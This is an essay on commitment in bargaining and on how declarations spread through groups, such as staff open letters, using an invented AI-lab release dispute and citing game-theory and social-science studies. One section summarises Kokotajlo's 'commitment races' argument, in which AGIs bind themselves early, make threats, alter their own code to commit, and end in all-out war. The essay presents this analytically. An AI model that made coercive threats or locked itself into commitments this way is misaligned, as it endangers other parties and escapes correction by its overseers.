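If commitments always hold, this is another game of Chicken. The problem is worse if each attempt holds only half the time. Against a rival who tries to commit to taking everything, a department head averages 37.5 by trying too and 25 by staying flexible. Against a rival who doesn't try, she averages 75 by trying and 50 by staying flexible. Trying is clearly better in both cases, even allowing for the small cost of committing, which these figures leave out. Both therefore try, and one time in four both commitments hold and neither gets anything. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that such clashes may be unavoidable when people can commit only before the talks begin and can't be sure that their commitments will hold. Both conditions are plausible for a director who speaks to the press the week before a board meeting.

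Very weak commitments do little damage, though, because even when people make extreme demands, they are seldom bound by them. If each attempt held only one time in ten, both would hold one time in a hundred and each department head would lose half a unit on average. Tatur proved a general version of this in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*. As the power to commit shrinks to nothing, the outcome approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula based on the product of the two sides' gains from a deal, adjusted for bargaining power.

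Tarar and Leventoğlu returned to the subject in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009), this time with failed talks leading to war. Unlike in Fearon's models, each side knows everything about the other from the start, so threats convey no information and serve only as leverage. War can still happen in equilibrium if both sides make such threats. They also suggested that leaders may call disputed territory indivisible just to extract a larger concession, in which case a compromise is still possible. A chief executive who says a model cannot be half released may be doing the same, and a small trial release could still be possible.

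### Deals that set a precedent

Most of these models treat a negotiation as a single event, but the two departments will have to divide computing time again next year. Pei studied two players who bargain repeatedly, each time choosing whether to stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they agreed on. If their commitments clash, both get nothing for that period and the old division remains the default.

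A concession is now much more damaging, because it becomes the starting point for every later negotiation. Pei nevertheless found equilibria in which patient players commit to demanding exactly half nearly all the time, provided that committing costs little. Demanding half protects a player from yielding at the wrong moment and getting stuck with a bad precedent, and both sides can make that demand without conflict.

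The arrangement works only with a little uncertainty. If one player were certain to demand half, the other could stay flexible and save the small cost of committing. The first player would then be tempted to demand everything and keep it as the new default. In Pei's equilibria, the players therefore occasionally stay flexible or demand everything, but less and less often as they become more patient and the cost of committing falls. The result also depends on the players' own deals setting the default. When outside events set it, players go back to demanding everything or staying flexible.

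Pei proved that this moderate behaviour is possible, but not that people will settle into it. Some experimental evidence does support moderation. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), 288 students in Jena divided €12 in pairs, with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. One student proposed a split and the other set the smallest share she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. Some groups played this ordinary version. In others, either the responder alone or both students could first bind themselves to a minimum share, which the computer enforced.

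A selfish responder who can bind herself should demand €10, since the proposer can get only €2 without a deal, but no responder did. Their commitments averaged about €6.40, and when both students could commit, nearly all of them eventually chose €5 or €6. By the last round, pairs were more likely to agree than in the ordinary version, by 21 percentage points when only the responder could commit and by 26 points when both could.

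This is encouraging, but the students had advantages that a divided board may lack. Half of €12 is an obvious fair split, while people who disagree about whether a model is dangerous may see no fair midpoint between shipping and waiting. The students also had 16 rounds to learn. Their commitments always held, so the experiment did not test what happens when each side bets that the other's commitment will fail.

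People who know each other may also reach agreement more easily. In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, conceding is costly, but bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. Dutta modelled familiarity by assuming that they would renegotiate any plan that left both worse off than necessary.

### Unanimity and majority rule

When more than two people bargain, the voting rule changes how much anyone gains from committing. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, modelled a group in which each member declares the smallest share she will accept in return for her vote. Each declaration binds with a given probability. Otherwise the member has a "loophole" and can accept less, for instance because new evidence gives her an excuse to reconsider. A randomly chosen member then proposes a division. If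 the vote fails, the group goes to another round, and the delay makes any deal less valuable.

If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay. The arithmetic is simplest in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023), an earlier version in which the proposer is not bound by her own commitment. Suppose that three members divide 100, each commitment holds 80% of the time, and each round of delay takes 10% off the value of a deal. The formulas then imply that each member demands about 49 and can expect about 25 if the round fails. The other two members' commitments both hold 64% of the time. Meeting their demands would then leave the proposer with only about 2, so she lets the round fail. Each member gets 28.3 on average, compared with 33.3 from an immediate deal.

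A member acting alone would have to lower her demand to about 25 to make a deal possible when another member's commitment also holds. She expects about that much from waiting anyway, so she does better to keep demanding 49 and hope that the other member has a loophole.

The group might instead start with moderate demands that are all compatible. But then every loophole frees up some of the 100, which goes to the proposer, and the other members are tempted to raise their demands to capture it. With three members, immediate agreement is possible in equilibrium only if commitments hold at least 50% of the time, or about 63% if the proposer's own commitment can bind too. In a larger group, somebody is more likely to have a loophole, so the temptation grows. With nine members, even commitments that hold 90% of the time are too unreliable for immediate agreement.

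Majority rule removes the problem. If two votes out of three are enough, the proposer needs only one partner and chooses the one who demands less. A member who insists on 49 is likely to get nothing, so the members undercut each other until nobody demands more than she could expect to get by waiting. Miettinen and Vanberg proved that the same result holds under any rule short of unanimity, even one that requires all votes but one.

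A single director on a company board that votes by majority has little reason to take an extreme public position, since the others can outvote him. But a decision can need several people's consent even if no rule mentions unanimity. At OpenAI, a release can go ahead only if neither the chief executive nor the Foundation's safety committee objects. The committee may vote by majority internally, but it and the chief executive each have a veto over the release, so each can gain by committing to a position.

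The bargaining model is not a good reason for a lab to drop its vetoes, because it assumes that the quickest agreement is the best one and that only the division is in dispute. Delay may be necessary when an AI model has untested risks. As Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledged, Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo had shown in 2002 that a majority can settle too early if the amount to be divided changes over time. A proposer can win just enough votes for a poor deal today, when a unanimity rule would have made the group wait for a better one. A majority can also impose losses on those it leaves out.

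### Committing before thinking

Crawford's bargainers don't know how painful a retreat will be, but they understand the game they are playing. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that also have to decide how long to think before committing. He calls them "consequentialists", meaning that they choose only by looking at future consequences and don't care how a situation came about.

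Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in without retaliating. It doesn't care whether a threat is unfair, so it will also give in to a credible one unless it is worried enough about its reputation. If two such agents divide 100 units with a penalty of 15, the one that learns of its rival's claim before making its own will accept 40. If it had committed before finding out, the rival might have given way instead. So an agent can gain by knowing less about its rival when it commits.

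An agent that works out by reasoning that its rival will claim 60 is in the same position as one that has heard the claim, and it will give way too. An agent commits first if it does so before hearing or working out what the other has committed to, which is why Kokotajlo said that "first" doesn't refer to the time on a clock. Each agent therefore has a reason to stop investigating and bind itself early, even though both would make better commitments if they waited.

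He compared this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would rather take the money just before the other does. Committing while still ignorant, as the chief executive did in the invented dispute, is equivalent to taking the money.

The worst outcome is that two agents, unaware of each other, make incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo imagined two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities as broad as a human's, that each decide to punish bullies heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution. The other sets the limit by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

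Two reasonable standards can lead to different divisions. Suppose two agents divide 100 units, but one of them has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, which maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 67 to the agent that could use all 100 and 33 to the other, so that each gets two-thirds of its maximum. If each agent follows the standard that favours it, one asks for 67 and the other for 50. Each believes it is asking only for its fair share and that the other is a bully.

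Kokotajlo gave several reasons why AGIs might threaten each other more often than humans do, which is fairly rarely. He thought that they could bind themselves much more firmly, since they could "just alter the code", and could more easily convince others that they had done so. Some might also be hard to retaliate against, or might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would hear how they had behaved. He added that humans do make brutal threats and fight destructive wars, particularly where nobody is in charge.

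Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but did not want to rely on it. He said he held his claims weakly and wasn't certain the problem was big, though he added in 2020 that he considered it among the most important things to think about.

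### Ways out of the race

One response is to refuse to yield to any commitment someone made to exploit you. Suppose the research head, facing a penalty of 15, has a policy of answering every claim of 60 with her own claim of 60. If the product head knows this in advance, claiming will get her 35 instead of 60, so she makes no claim and they split the time evenly. But if the product head claims before she hears of the policy, the research head has to accept 35 instead of 40 to carry it out. A consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense would then drop the policy. To keep to it, the research head must care about how the claim came about, or must have bound herself beforehand, which puts her back in the race to commit first. She also has to distinguish exploitation from a reasonable request, which Kokotajlo's two AGIs failed to do.

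Each side could make a less rigid, conditional commitment, such as promising to ask for 50 if the other asks for no more than 50, and for 60 otherwise. If both can check the promise, neither gains by claiming more than 50. This can work well between parties who share an idea of what is fair, but they still have to agree on the condition that triggers retaliation. It does not help against a rival who has already made an unconditional claim. Kokotajlo replied to those who proposed cleverer commitments that the race pushes agents to commit before they are clever enough to think of them.

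Some decision theorists favour updateless decision-making, which means following the policy that would have looked best before one learned the facts of the present situation. An updateless agent can refuse to give in to a threat even when giving in would now be better for it, because a rival that can predict its policy of refusing has less reason to make threats.

Kokotajlo objected that becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once. No real agent can work out all the implications beforehand, so it must still decide how long to think before adopting its policy, and it is again under pressure to hurry. The pressure is particularly strong in acausal bargaining, where agents respond to predictions of each other's reasoning and may never communicate. Bluffing is impossible there, and every agent wants to settle its policy before the others predict it. Being updateless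 also doesn't determine which policy an agent adopts. Two agents could each decide in advance that the best policy is to claim 60 and never yield, and neither would yield when they met.

When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He later wrote that he was glad he had no way to commit himself.

### Boards are not self-modifying machines

Human boards have some of the same incentives. A director may want to state his position before the tests are finished because he expects others to adjust to it. He may also avoid learning how strongly the chief executive feels, since knowing would make it harder to hold out. The disagreement about bullying could also arise in a lab. Safety researchers might see a demand for outside testing as a minimum requirement, while the product team sees it as an attempt to block the release. If each group has promised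 to go public when the other behaves unreasonably, both may believe they are only keeping their word.

But the argument that ignorance is an advantage depends on commitments that hold almost perfectly. If two directors make incompatible promises without knowing about each other's, they can still talk, find an excuse and back down with some embarrassment, whereas Kokotajlo's AGIs would go on fighting. With a penalty of 15, the two department heads end up with 35 each after backing down. A director also can't predict his colleague's actions accurately enough to give in because of the prediction, and she can't be sure that he has really bound himself.

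Reputation also protects a board. Kokotajlo accepted that when the stakes are low enough, even a consequentialist won't give in to a bully if doing so would invite more bullying later. Directors who expect to work together for years have a similar reason not to exploit or reward early announcements. This protection is weaker in a crisis that may end with some of them leaving. Kokotajlo also noted that repeated dealings don't always stop the party that commits first from controlling the others.

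Organisations come closest to near-perfect binding when they act instead of making an announcement. A lab that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot get back the copies people have downloaded. If the chief executive had published the weights on Tuesday, the testers' report on Friday could not have changed the outcome, even if she, the board and the staff had all wanted to reverse it.

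## How declarations spread through a group

The chief executive and the chair in the invented dispute both depend on people who haven't spoken yet. Suppose the lab has 100 employees, and one of them posts an open letter asking the board to hold the release until the outside testers report. The letter has 20 signatures by evening and 90 by the next morning. Staff at AI labs have signed such documents, as at OpenAI in November 2023 and in a 2026 staff statement.

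People may sign a letter for different reasons, so a director who sees 90 names can't safely assume that 90 people looked at the model and found it dangerous. Some may have been unwilling to sign until others had, or may have trusted the earlier signers' judgement more than their own. Others may have thought the model was dangerous for months but been afraid to say so, or may have signed because the letter looked likely to succeed. Social scientists have modelled each of these possibilities. The models differ on how strong the signatures are as evidence, and on what would happen to the signatures if the testers found nothing wrong.

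### Waiting for company

A threshold is the number of others who must act before a given person will join. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, applied the idea to riots, strikes and leaving boring lectures. A person's threshold depends on what they stand to gain and lose by joining. Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured teachers, because untenured teachers face more danger when few others strike.

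His main example was a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot, but it works just as well for the letter. One employee has a threshold of 0 and will sign alone. The other 99 employees have different thresholds, one at each number from 1 to 99. The first signature is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to sign, those two signatures are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have signed.

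If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first employee signs, nobody is willing to be second, and the letter ends with one name. The two workforces are almost identical, but Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

More generally, let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

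r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the letter stops growing once F(r) = r. The average threshold is a poor guide to where that happens. Granovetter took a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25 and changed only the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. As it rose to about 12.2, the final number of rioters crept up to about six. Just beyond that point, it jumped to nearly 100.

Chance also affects how many people sign. Suppose the thresholds in a very large workforce are evenly spread, as in the first example, but the letter reaches 100 people chosen at random. In 37% of cases, none of them will sign first. In another 14%, exactly one person is willing to sign first and nobody is willing to sign second. So more than half of such letters would end with one signature or none, even though the workforce is the same every time.

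People also pay more attention to some colleagues than to others. Granovetter imagined someone who will join a riot once half of a crowd of 100 has joined. So far 48 have, including 15 of the 20 people she knows. She counts each friend twice, which gives her 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so she joins. But in computer simulations of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, adding friendships usually broke the chain of joining, and for most settings the most common result was a single rioter.

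Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to any one person, and so more predictable. In the letter that stopped at one name, two employees have a threshold of 2. If each had a 10% chance every day of signing while there was still only one signature, one of them would probably sign within a week, and the other 98 would follow. A single missing person therefore matters less if the letter is open for two weeks than if it is open for an afternoon.

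Granovetter took thresholds as given. *Collective Behavior with Endogenous Thresholds* (Xue, 2006) instead derives them from people's strategies. In its model, the outcome depends on when people move and whether they can reverse their moves. People also have an extra reason to join, which is to encourage others to follow.

### Trusting the people who went first

Thresholds can arise because acting is safer when more people do it. People also sometimes follow others when joining them brings no benefit in itself, because the others may know something they don't. An informational cascade is a run of choices in which people follow those before them and ignore their own evidence.

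Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrated herd behaviour with two neighbouring restaurants. Before anyone arrives, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each of 100 diners also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the diner with the only tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner infers that the first had a tip for A. It cancels her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% and chooses A too. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice. The third diner is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone after, and all 100 choose A.

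Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often such a run goes wrong. Suppose the letter claims that the model is dangerous, and the claim is as likely to be right as wrong. Each employee has seen evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. They decide one after another whether to sign, knowing what earlier employees did, and each wants to sign only if the claim is probably right. An employee who thinks the claim is equally likely to be right or wrong flips a coin.

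The first employee follows her own evidence. If she signs, the second knows that her evidence supported the letter. He signs if his evidence supports it too. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he flips a coin.

Suppose the first two employees have signed, and the third has evidence against the letter. Her evidence cancels the first employee's, so her judgment depends on the second signature, which might have come from a coin flip. The second employee signs with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 if the claim is right, and 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 if it is wrong. The probability that the claim is right is therefore 0.85/(0.85 + 0.65), or about 57%. She signs despite her own evidence, and everyone after her signs whatever their evidence.

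If the claim is right, the first two employees both sign 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5% of the time and both refuse 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5% of the time. Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. In the remaining 21% of cases the two disagree, and the third employee is in the same position as the first. The chance of ending in the wrong cascade is therefore 19.5 / (59.5 + 19.5), or 24.7%, and it is the same if the claim is wrong. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is about 0.04%.

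One employee acting on her own evidence would be wrong 30% of the time, so a cascade of any length is barely more reliable than one person. If nine employees voted secretly on their own evidence, the majority would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Some wrong cascades happen because undecided people flip a coin. If they followed their own evidence instead, about 15% of cascades would be wrong.

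In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, if the best-informed person decides first, everybody copies her, and the group never uses what the rest know. If the first person's evidence is slightly worse than everyone else's rather than slightly better, the second person relies on his own evidence and reveals it. This leaves people from the third onwards better off, so the best-informed person should ideally go last.

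Unlike most bandwagons, a cascade does not become harder to stop as it grows, because names after the first two add no information. The odds that the letter is right are about 3 to 1 after the second signature, and they stay there. Suppose a public report then contradicts the letter and is only 65% reliable, which is less reliable than any employee's own evidence. The report lowers the odds to about 1.6 to 1. An employee whose own evidence is also against the letter now thinks the letter has a 41% chance of being right and refuses to sign, which breaks the cascade however many people have already signed.

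Bikhchandani and colleagues cited the adoption of hybrid corn in a New Mexico village as a possible real case. The new seed yielded three times as much as the old, and the share of the 84 growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse. This shows how quickly a group can reverse itself, although many growers may have tasted the corn themselves rather than followed others.

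Nobody in the model can take back a choice. Real signers can, but withdrawing a public signature may carry an audience cost, such as embarrassment. Suppose having one's name on the letter is worth 0.5 if the letter is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. For the employee who now thinks the letter has a 41% chance of being right, keeping her name on it is worth about −0.09. She would no longer sign, but she would also not withdraw if the embarrassment outweighed that loss. New facts might therefore stop a list of signatures from growing without making it shorter.

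### Opinions people had been hiding

The late signers in a cascade would not have signed on their own evidence, but in other groups most people may have agreed with the letter all along. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) set out to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everybody, including their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah left, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. The revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, predicted victory in public but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

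Kuran distinguished a person's private preference, which is how she would vote in a secret ballot, from the preference she expresses in public. Misrepresenting one's private preference is called preference falsification. In his model, each person weighs the discomfort of falsifying her preference against the rewards and punishments for publicly supporting each side. Each side's rewards grow with its number of supporters. People ignore their own effect on the outcome because one more supporter hardly matters.

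In one of Kuran's examples, nobody openly supports the opposition at first. If people come to expect less than 20% to do so, support falls back to zero. If they expect more than 20%, the keenest opponents of the government declare themselves, then slightly less keen ones, and eventually everybody. A trivial event can raise expectations past 20%. In another example, where fewer people privately want change and the opposition has less to offer its supporters, no change in expectations can start a revolution.

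Growing discontent isn't enough on its own to make people speak out. In a third example, 20% of the population privately wants the most radical change available, and still nobody speaks. The engineers at a lab may all doubt a release but praise it in meetings, each taking the others' praise as a sign that she is alone in her doubts. When change comes, it is sudden, and people then reveal so many old grievances that it seems to have been inevitable.

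Once nearly everyone has signed the letter, pressure can also lead an employee who privately favours the release to sign. A list with 95 names out of 100 may therefore overstate support for the letter, which the earlier silence had understated. Kuran's model implies that the people most opposed to the letter hold out longest, because pretending is hardest for them. He noted that some of the Shah's supporters stood by him at great risk even after his fall.

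The theory is hard to test after the fact, because people on the winning side have good reason to say they secretly agreed with it all along. An anonymous survey taken before the letter would be much better evidence.

### Joining when it might work

Employees might also agree with the letter and feel free to say so, but not want to sign it if it is going to fail. Each must then guess what the others will do, knowing that the others are guessing too. Game theorists study this with global games, in which every player has a slightly different private estimate of the situation.

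*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) begins with a simple case. Suppose the board will delay the release if at least a share θ of the staff sign a letter, where θ is the strength of the status quo. A signer gets 1 − c if the letter succeeds and −c if it fails, where c is the cost of signing. Someone who doesn't sign gets 0.

If everyone knows that θ is 0.6, there are two equilibria. The employees all sign and win if they expect each other to sign, and nobody signs if they expect nobody else to. The payoffs don't determine which will happen. Morris and Shin's *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* shows that, in a model of speculators attacking a currency, small private errors in what each speculator knows leave only one equilibrium.

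To see why, take an employee whose estimate of θ leaves her just undecided. She can't tell whether her colleagues' estimates are mostly higher or lower than hers. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, showed that in games of this kind she should treat every possible turnout, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. The chance that turnout reaches θ is then 1 − θ. She signs if this is greater than c, which means that when private estimates are very accurate the letter succeeds only if

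θ < 1 − c

If the penalty for signing is 0.3, the letter succeeds if it needs signatures from less than 70% of the staff. Almost everyone signs if it needs 60%, and almost nobody signs if it needs 80%, although the staff would have won by signing together. Near 70%, a small change in the board's stubbornness can therefore determine whether almost everyone or almost nobody signs. A small change in the penalty can have the same effect, for example when a rumour spreads that the chief executive is keeping a record of names.

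A failed letter also makes the next one harder. Angeletos and colleagues modelled repeated attempts and found that people learn from each failure that the status quo is stronger than they had hoped. If a strong attempt fails, nobody tries again until enough new private information has arrived. Even then, another attempt may not happen, because it still depends on what people expect of one another. Long quiet periods can therefore alternate with sudden attempts, even if the strength of the status quo never changes.

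### News that everybody sees

There is a single outcome only when people are slightly unsure of what the others know. An accurate public announcement removes that doubt. If a trusted director tells the whole staff that the board will give way at exactly 60%, the figure becomes common knowledge, both equilibria return, and the result again depends on what the employees expect of one another.

In the model of Angeletos and colleagues, a single outcome is guaranteed only if

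β ≥ α² / 2π

where α is the precision of the public information and β that of the private information. Precision is one divided by the square of the standard deviation, which here measures the typical size of an error. Suppose public information about θ has a typical error of 20 percentage points. Private estimates must then have a typical error of about 10 points or less. If the public error is halved to 10 points, the private one has to fall to about 2.5. Better public information can therefore make the result less certain, even though everyone knows more about the board.

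Public news also carries more weight in these games than its content alone would justify, because it tells people what others have heard. Morris and Shin's "publicity multiplier" is the ratio of its full effect to the effect of its content alone. They calculated it for a game in which people decide whether to invest and the payoff is higher if others invest too. Their formula gives a peak multiplier of about 2 when public and private signals both have a standard deviation of 1, and about 3 when both have a standard deviation of 0.65.

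Morris and Shin describe in *Global Games* how the political scientist Michael Chwe looked for this effect in television advertising. An advertisement during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, costs more per viewer than one on a less popular programme. Chwe argued that advertisers pay more because each viewer knows that millions of others are watching. This should matter for products that people want to buy if others do, such as a type of computer or a beer to share with friends, but not for batteries. He sorted products into these two groups by judgement and found that the makers of the first group were the ones who paid extra for large audiences. The evidence is indirect, since beer companies may have other reasons to advertise during football.

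By the same logic, an open letter on the company's main message board should have more effect than 100 private emails with the same text. A running count of signatures is also public information, and the employees produce it themselves. If the count shows 40 names by noon, everyone can see that everyone else has seen it. Morris and Shin noted in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007) that information players generate through their own actions, such as market prices, can help them coordinate and so make several outcomes possible again.

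### Telling the explanations apart

The table applies the models to three things an observer could check. The last column is about facts that weaken the case for the letter, such as a clean report from the outside testers.

| | Visible running count | Prominent early signer | New facts against the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | Brings in each new signer; growth stops at a gap | Counts as one name, unless people give it extra weight | Matter only if they raise thresholds; one withdrawal can then lead to others |
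| **Informational cascade** | The first few names matter and later ones add nothing | Everybody follows a signer known to be better informed | Even weak evidence can stop or reverse the run |
| **Preference falsification** | Shows that speaking up has become safer | Matters by raising expected support | Few withdraw, since most signers already held the view |
| **Coordination under uncertainty** | Can make success or failure self-fulfilling | Matters if the signature suggests that the board is weak | Matter if they make the letter look likely to fail |

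The count is the least helpful of the three for telling the models apart, because each model can produce a list that grows quickly. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a running tally is enough to sustain a cascade, even if nobody sees the individual names. But their tally was the number of people who joined minus the number who refused, and an open letter shows only who signed. Ninety signatures mean something different if 100 people have read the letter than if 1,000 have, and readers often don't know how many others have read it.

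Knowing why a prominent signer is influential helps explain how a declaration spreads. A respected safety researcher could start a cascade because people think she has seen the test results. A popular manager who knows nothing about the tests could not start one that way, but his name might reassure employees who fear for their jobs. A signer close to the board might show that the directors are wavering. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a similar case, in which a revolutionary vanguard acts in public before the population decides whether to join. The model excludes the possibility that the vanguard simply gives people a rallying point, so the vanguard can influence them only through the information its actions convey.

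Withdrawals provide the clearest evidence of why people signed, if one compares the response to different kinds of news. A clean test report should badly damage a cascade but have much less effect on people who were revealing a long-held opinion. A threat to dismiss the signers should do the reverse. It has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous, so it gives a signer in a pure cascade no reason to think the letter wrong, but it makes being honest or joining a losing side riskier. In practice, embarrassment about withdrawing will hide some of these differences, so it also helps to check whether new signatures stop.

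An anonymous survey could also help by asking employees what they have seen for themselves, rather than what they think of the letter. In a cascade, the letter would have many signatures even though the evidence employees reported was divided. If falsification was the cause, a secret vote held before the letter would already have shown a majority for it. Organisers could also test for the cause by hiding the count for a few days, which a later section discusses as a way to slow a race. People who sign only because others have signed should stop almost at once, while those with their own evidence would still sign.

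Real letters probably involve several of these processes. The first signers may be acting on evidence and the next ones on opinions they had kept hidden, while the last ones may sign only because they don't want their names to be missing.

### Tests with real people

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose one of two urns at random. One held two light marbles and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light, so a marble's color indicated the correct urn two times in three. Six students took turns looking at one marble in private and guessing the urn aloud, and each earned $2 for a correct guess. In the basic version, the earlier guesses were lopsided enough for a cascade in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them. Some cascades settled on the wrong urn because the first students had drawn misleading marbles.

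The students gained nothing by agreeing with one another, so this is good evidence that people will follow others for the information alone. The setting also favoured the theory, because everyone knew exactly how reliable a marble was and that each student had seen only one. An employee reading a list of names usually doesn't know what the earlier signers saw, or whether several of them relied on the same rumour.

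Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the coordination model in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Participants in groups of 15 chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid only if enough of the group chose it. A random number between 10 and 90 determined how much the risky option paid and how many people had to choose it for it to pay. In some sessions everybody saw this number, while in others each participant saw a private estimate that could be off by up to 10.

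Behaviour differed only slightly between the two kinds of session. Participants generally took the risk once the number was high enough. Their cutoffs were closer to the global-game prediction when they had private estimates. When everyone saw the number, they were somewhat more willing to take the risk, which moved them towards the best result for the whole group. Groups were about equally predictable in both conditions, so public information may make several outcomes possible in theory without making real groups erratic. However, participants did not see a running count of one another's choices, so the experiment doesn't test that feature of an open letter.

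For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked more than 1,200 university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join the annual democracy march on 1 July 2016 and how many others they expected to go. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many of their fellow students planned to take part, and afterwards they asked who had gone. Students became less likely to march when they learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that it would be lower.

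This is the opposite of what a threshold model implies, and it also contradicts the coordination model, in which a larger expected turnout is always a reason to join. People may have felt less needed at a large march. The result comes from one march in a movement that already had many supporters, and signing a letter at work differs from marching because it takes less time but leaves a name that the employer can read. Still, the result exposes an assumption in the global game above, where only signers benefit from success. If the board delays the release, everyone who wanted a delay gets one, including those who didn't sign. If the board will give way at 50 signatures, an employee who worries about her job has a good reason to sign when the count is 49 and much less reason when it is 60.

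## What early declarations do to deliberation

An employee who signs an open letter before the outside testers report their findings gives up some of the benefit of hearing them, as does a director who takes sides in a newspaper.

Suppose a board thinks a new model is 60% likely to be safe to release, and on Friday it will get the result of a test that is right 90% of the time. If the directors decide today, they will release the model and have a 60% chance of being right. If they wait and follow the test, they will have a 90% chance. Waiting therefore improves their chance of being right by 30 percentage points, which has to be weighed against any harm from the delay.

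All of that gain comes from cases where the test changes the decision. A bad result appears 42% of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1). The model is then unsafe with probability 0.36/0.42, or about 86%, so a board that goes ahead anyway is right only 14% of the time. Reversing the decision raises its chance of being right by about 71 points.

Now suppose a director has publicly backed the release and values being right at 100 units, so that each percentage point in his chance of being right is worth one unit. After a bad result, he will change his mind only if avoiding the embarrassment is worth less than 71 units to him. If it is worth more, he will vote for the release whatever the test finds, and he gains nothing by waiting until Friday. If most of the directors are in his position, the board is back to being right 60% of the time.

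A much smaller penalty is enough to block weaker evidence:

| How often the test is right | Board's accuracy if it waits | Gain from reversing after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 71 points |
| 80% | 80% | 45 points |
| 70% | 70% | 22 points |

A director with a penalty of 50 would still respond to the 90% test but would ignore the 80% one. Most of what people hear in a meeting, such as a colleague's objection or a doubtful figure in a report, is weaker than either test. So a penalty for reversing that is far too small to make anyone ignore a disaster may still stop people from responding to ordinary argument. Audiences probably also forgive a reversal more readily after a failed test than after a good conversation.

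### Sticking to a written answer

The calculation assumes that the director fears other people's reactions. But people may also stick to an answer that nobody else will ever see. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) tested this with 101 students in New York.

The experiment used a task devised by Solomon Asch, in which people say which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The task is easy, but on 24 of the 36 trials each student learned that the others had all picked the same wrong line. In the face-to-face version, the others were actors working for the experimenters. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and watched lights that supposedly showed the others' choices.

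Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned what the others had chosen. Each used an unsigned sheet they later threw away, a signed sheet they handed to the experimenter, or a toy writing pad they wiped clean after every trial. The table shows the average number of times, out of 24, that a student went along with the wrong answer.

| | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing written** | 7.1 | 5.9 |
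| **Pad wiped clean** | not tested | 3.9 |
| **Unsigned sheet** | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| **Signed sheet** | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Writing on a sheet cut these errors by 64% to 77%, even when students expected to throw the sheet away. Writing on the pad had a weaker effect. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students who wrote on paper felt somebody might see it, so even the unsigned sheets may have worked partly as a public commitment.

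Sticking to the first answer helped these students, because it was nearly always right. But they didn't know the majority was a trick, so they had good reason to think again when several people seemed to see the same lines differently. Students who had written an answer down gave that reason less weight. A director whose first impression was wrong would presumably be just as stubborn, although the experiment did not test this. Each condition also had only 11 to 15 students.

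A further group wrote nothing and competed in teams for theatre tickets, which would go to the most accurate teams. They followed the majority an average of 12.5 times out of 24, twice as often as anonymous students with no team, even though each mistake hurt their team's chances. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. People who think of themselves as good colleagues may therefore need to protect their first opinions by writing them down before the discussion. This also limits informational cascades, since later speakers have their own evidence in front of them.

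### Early votes in juries

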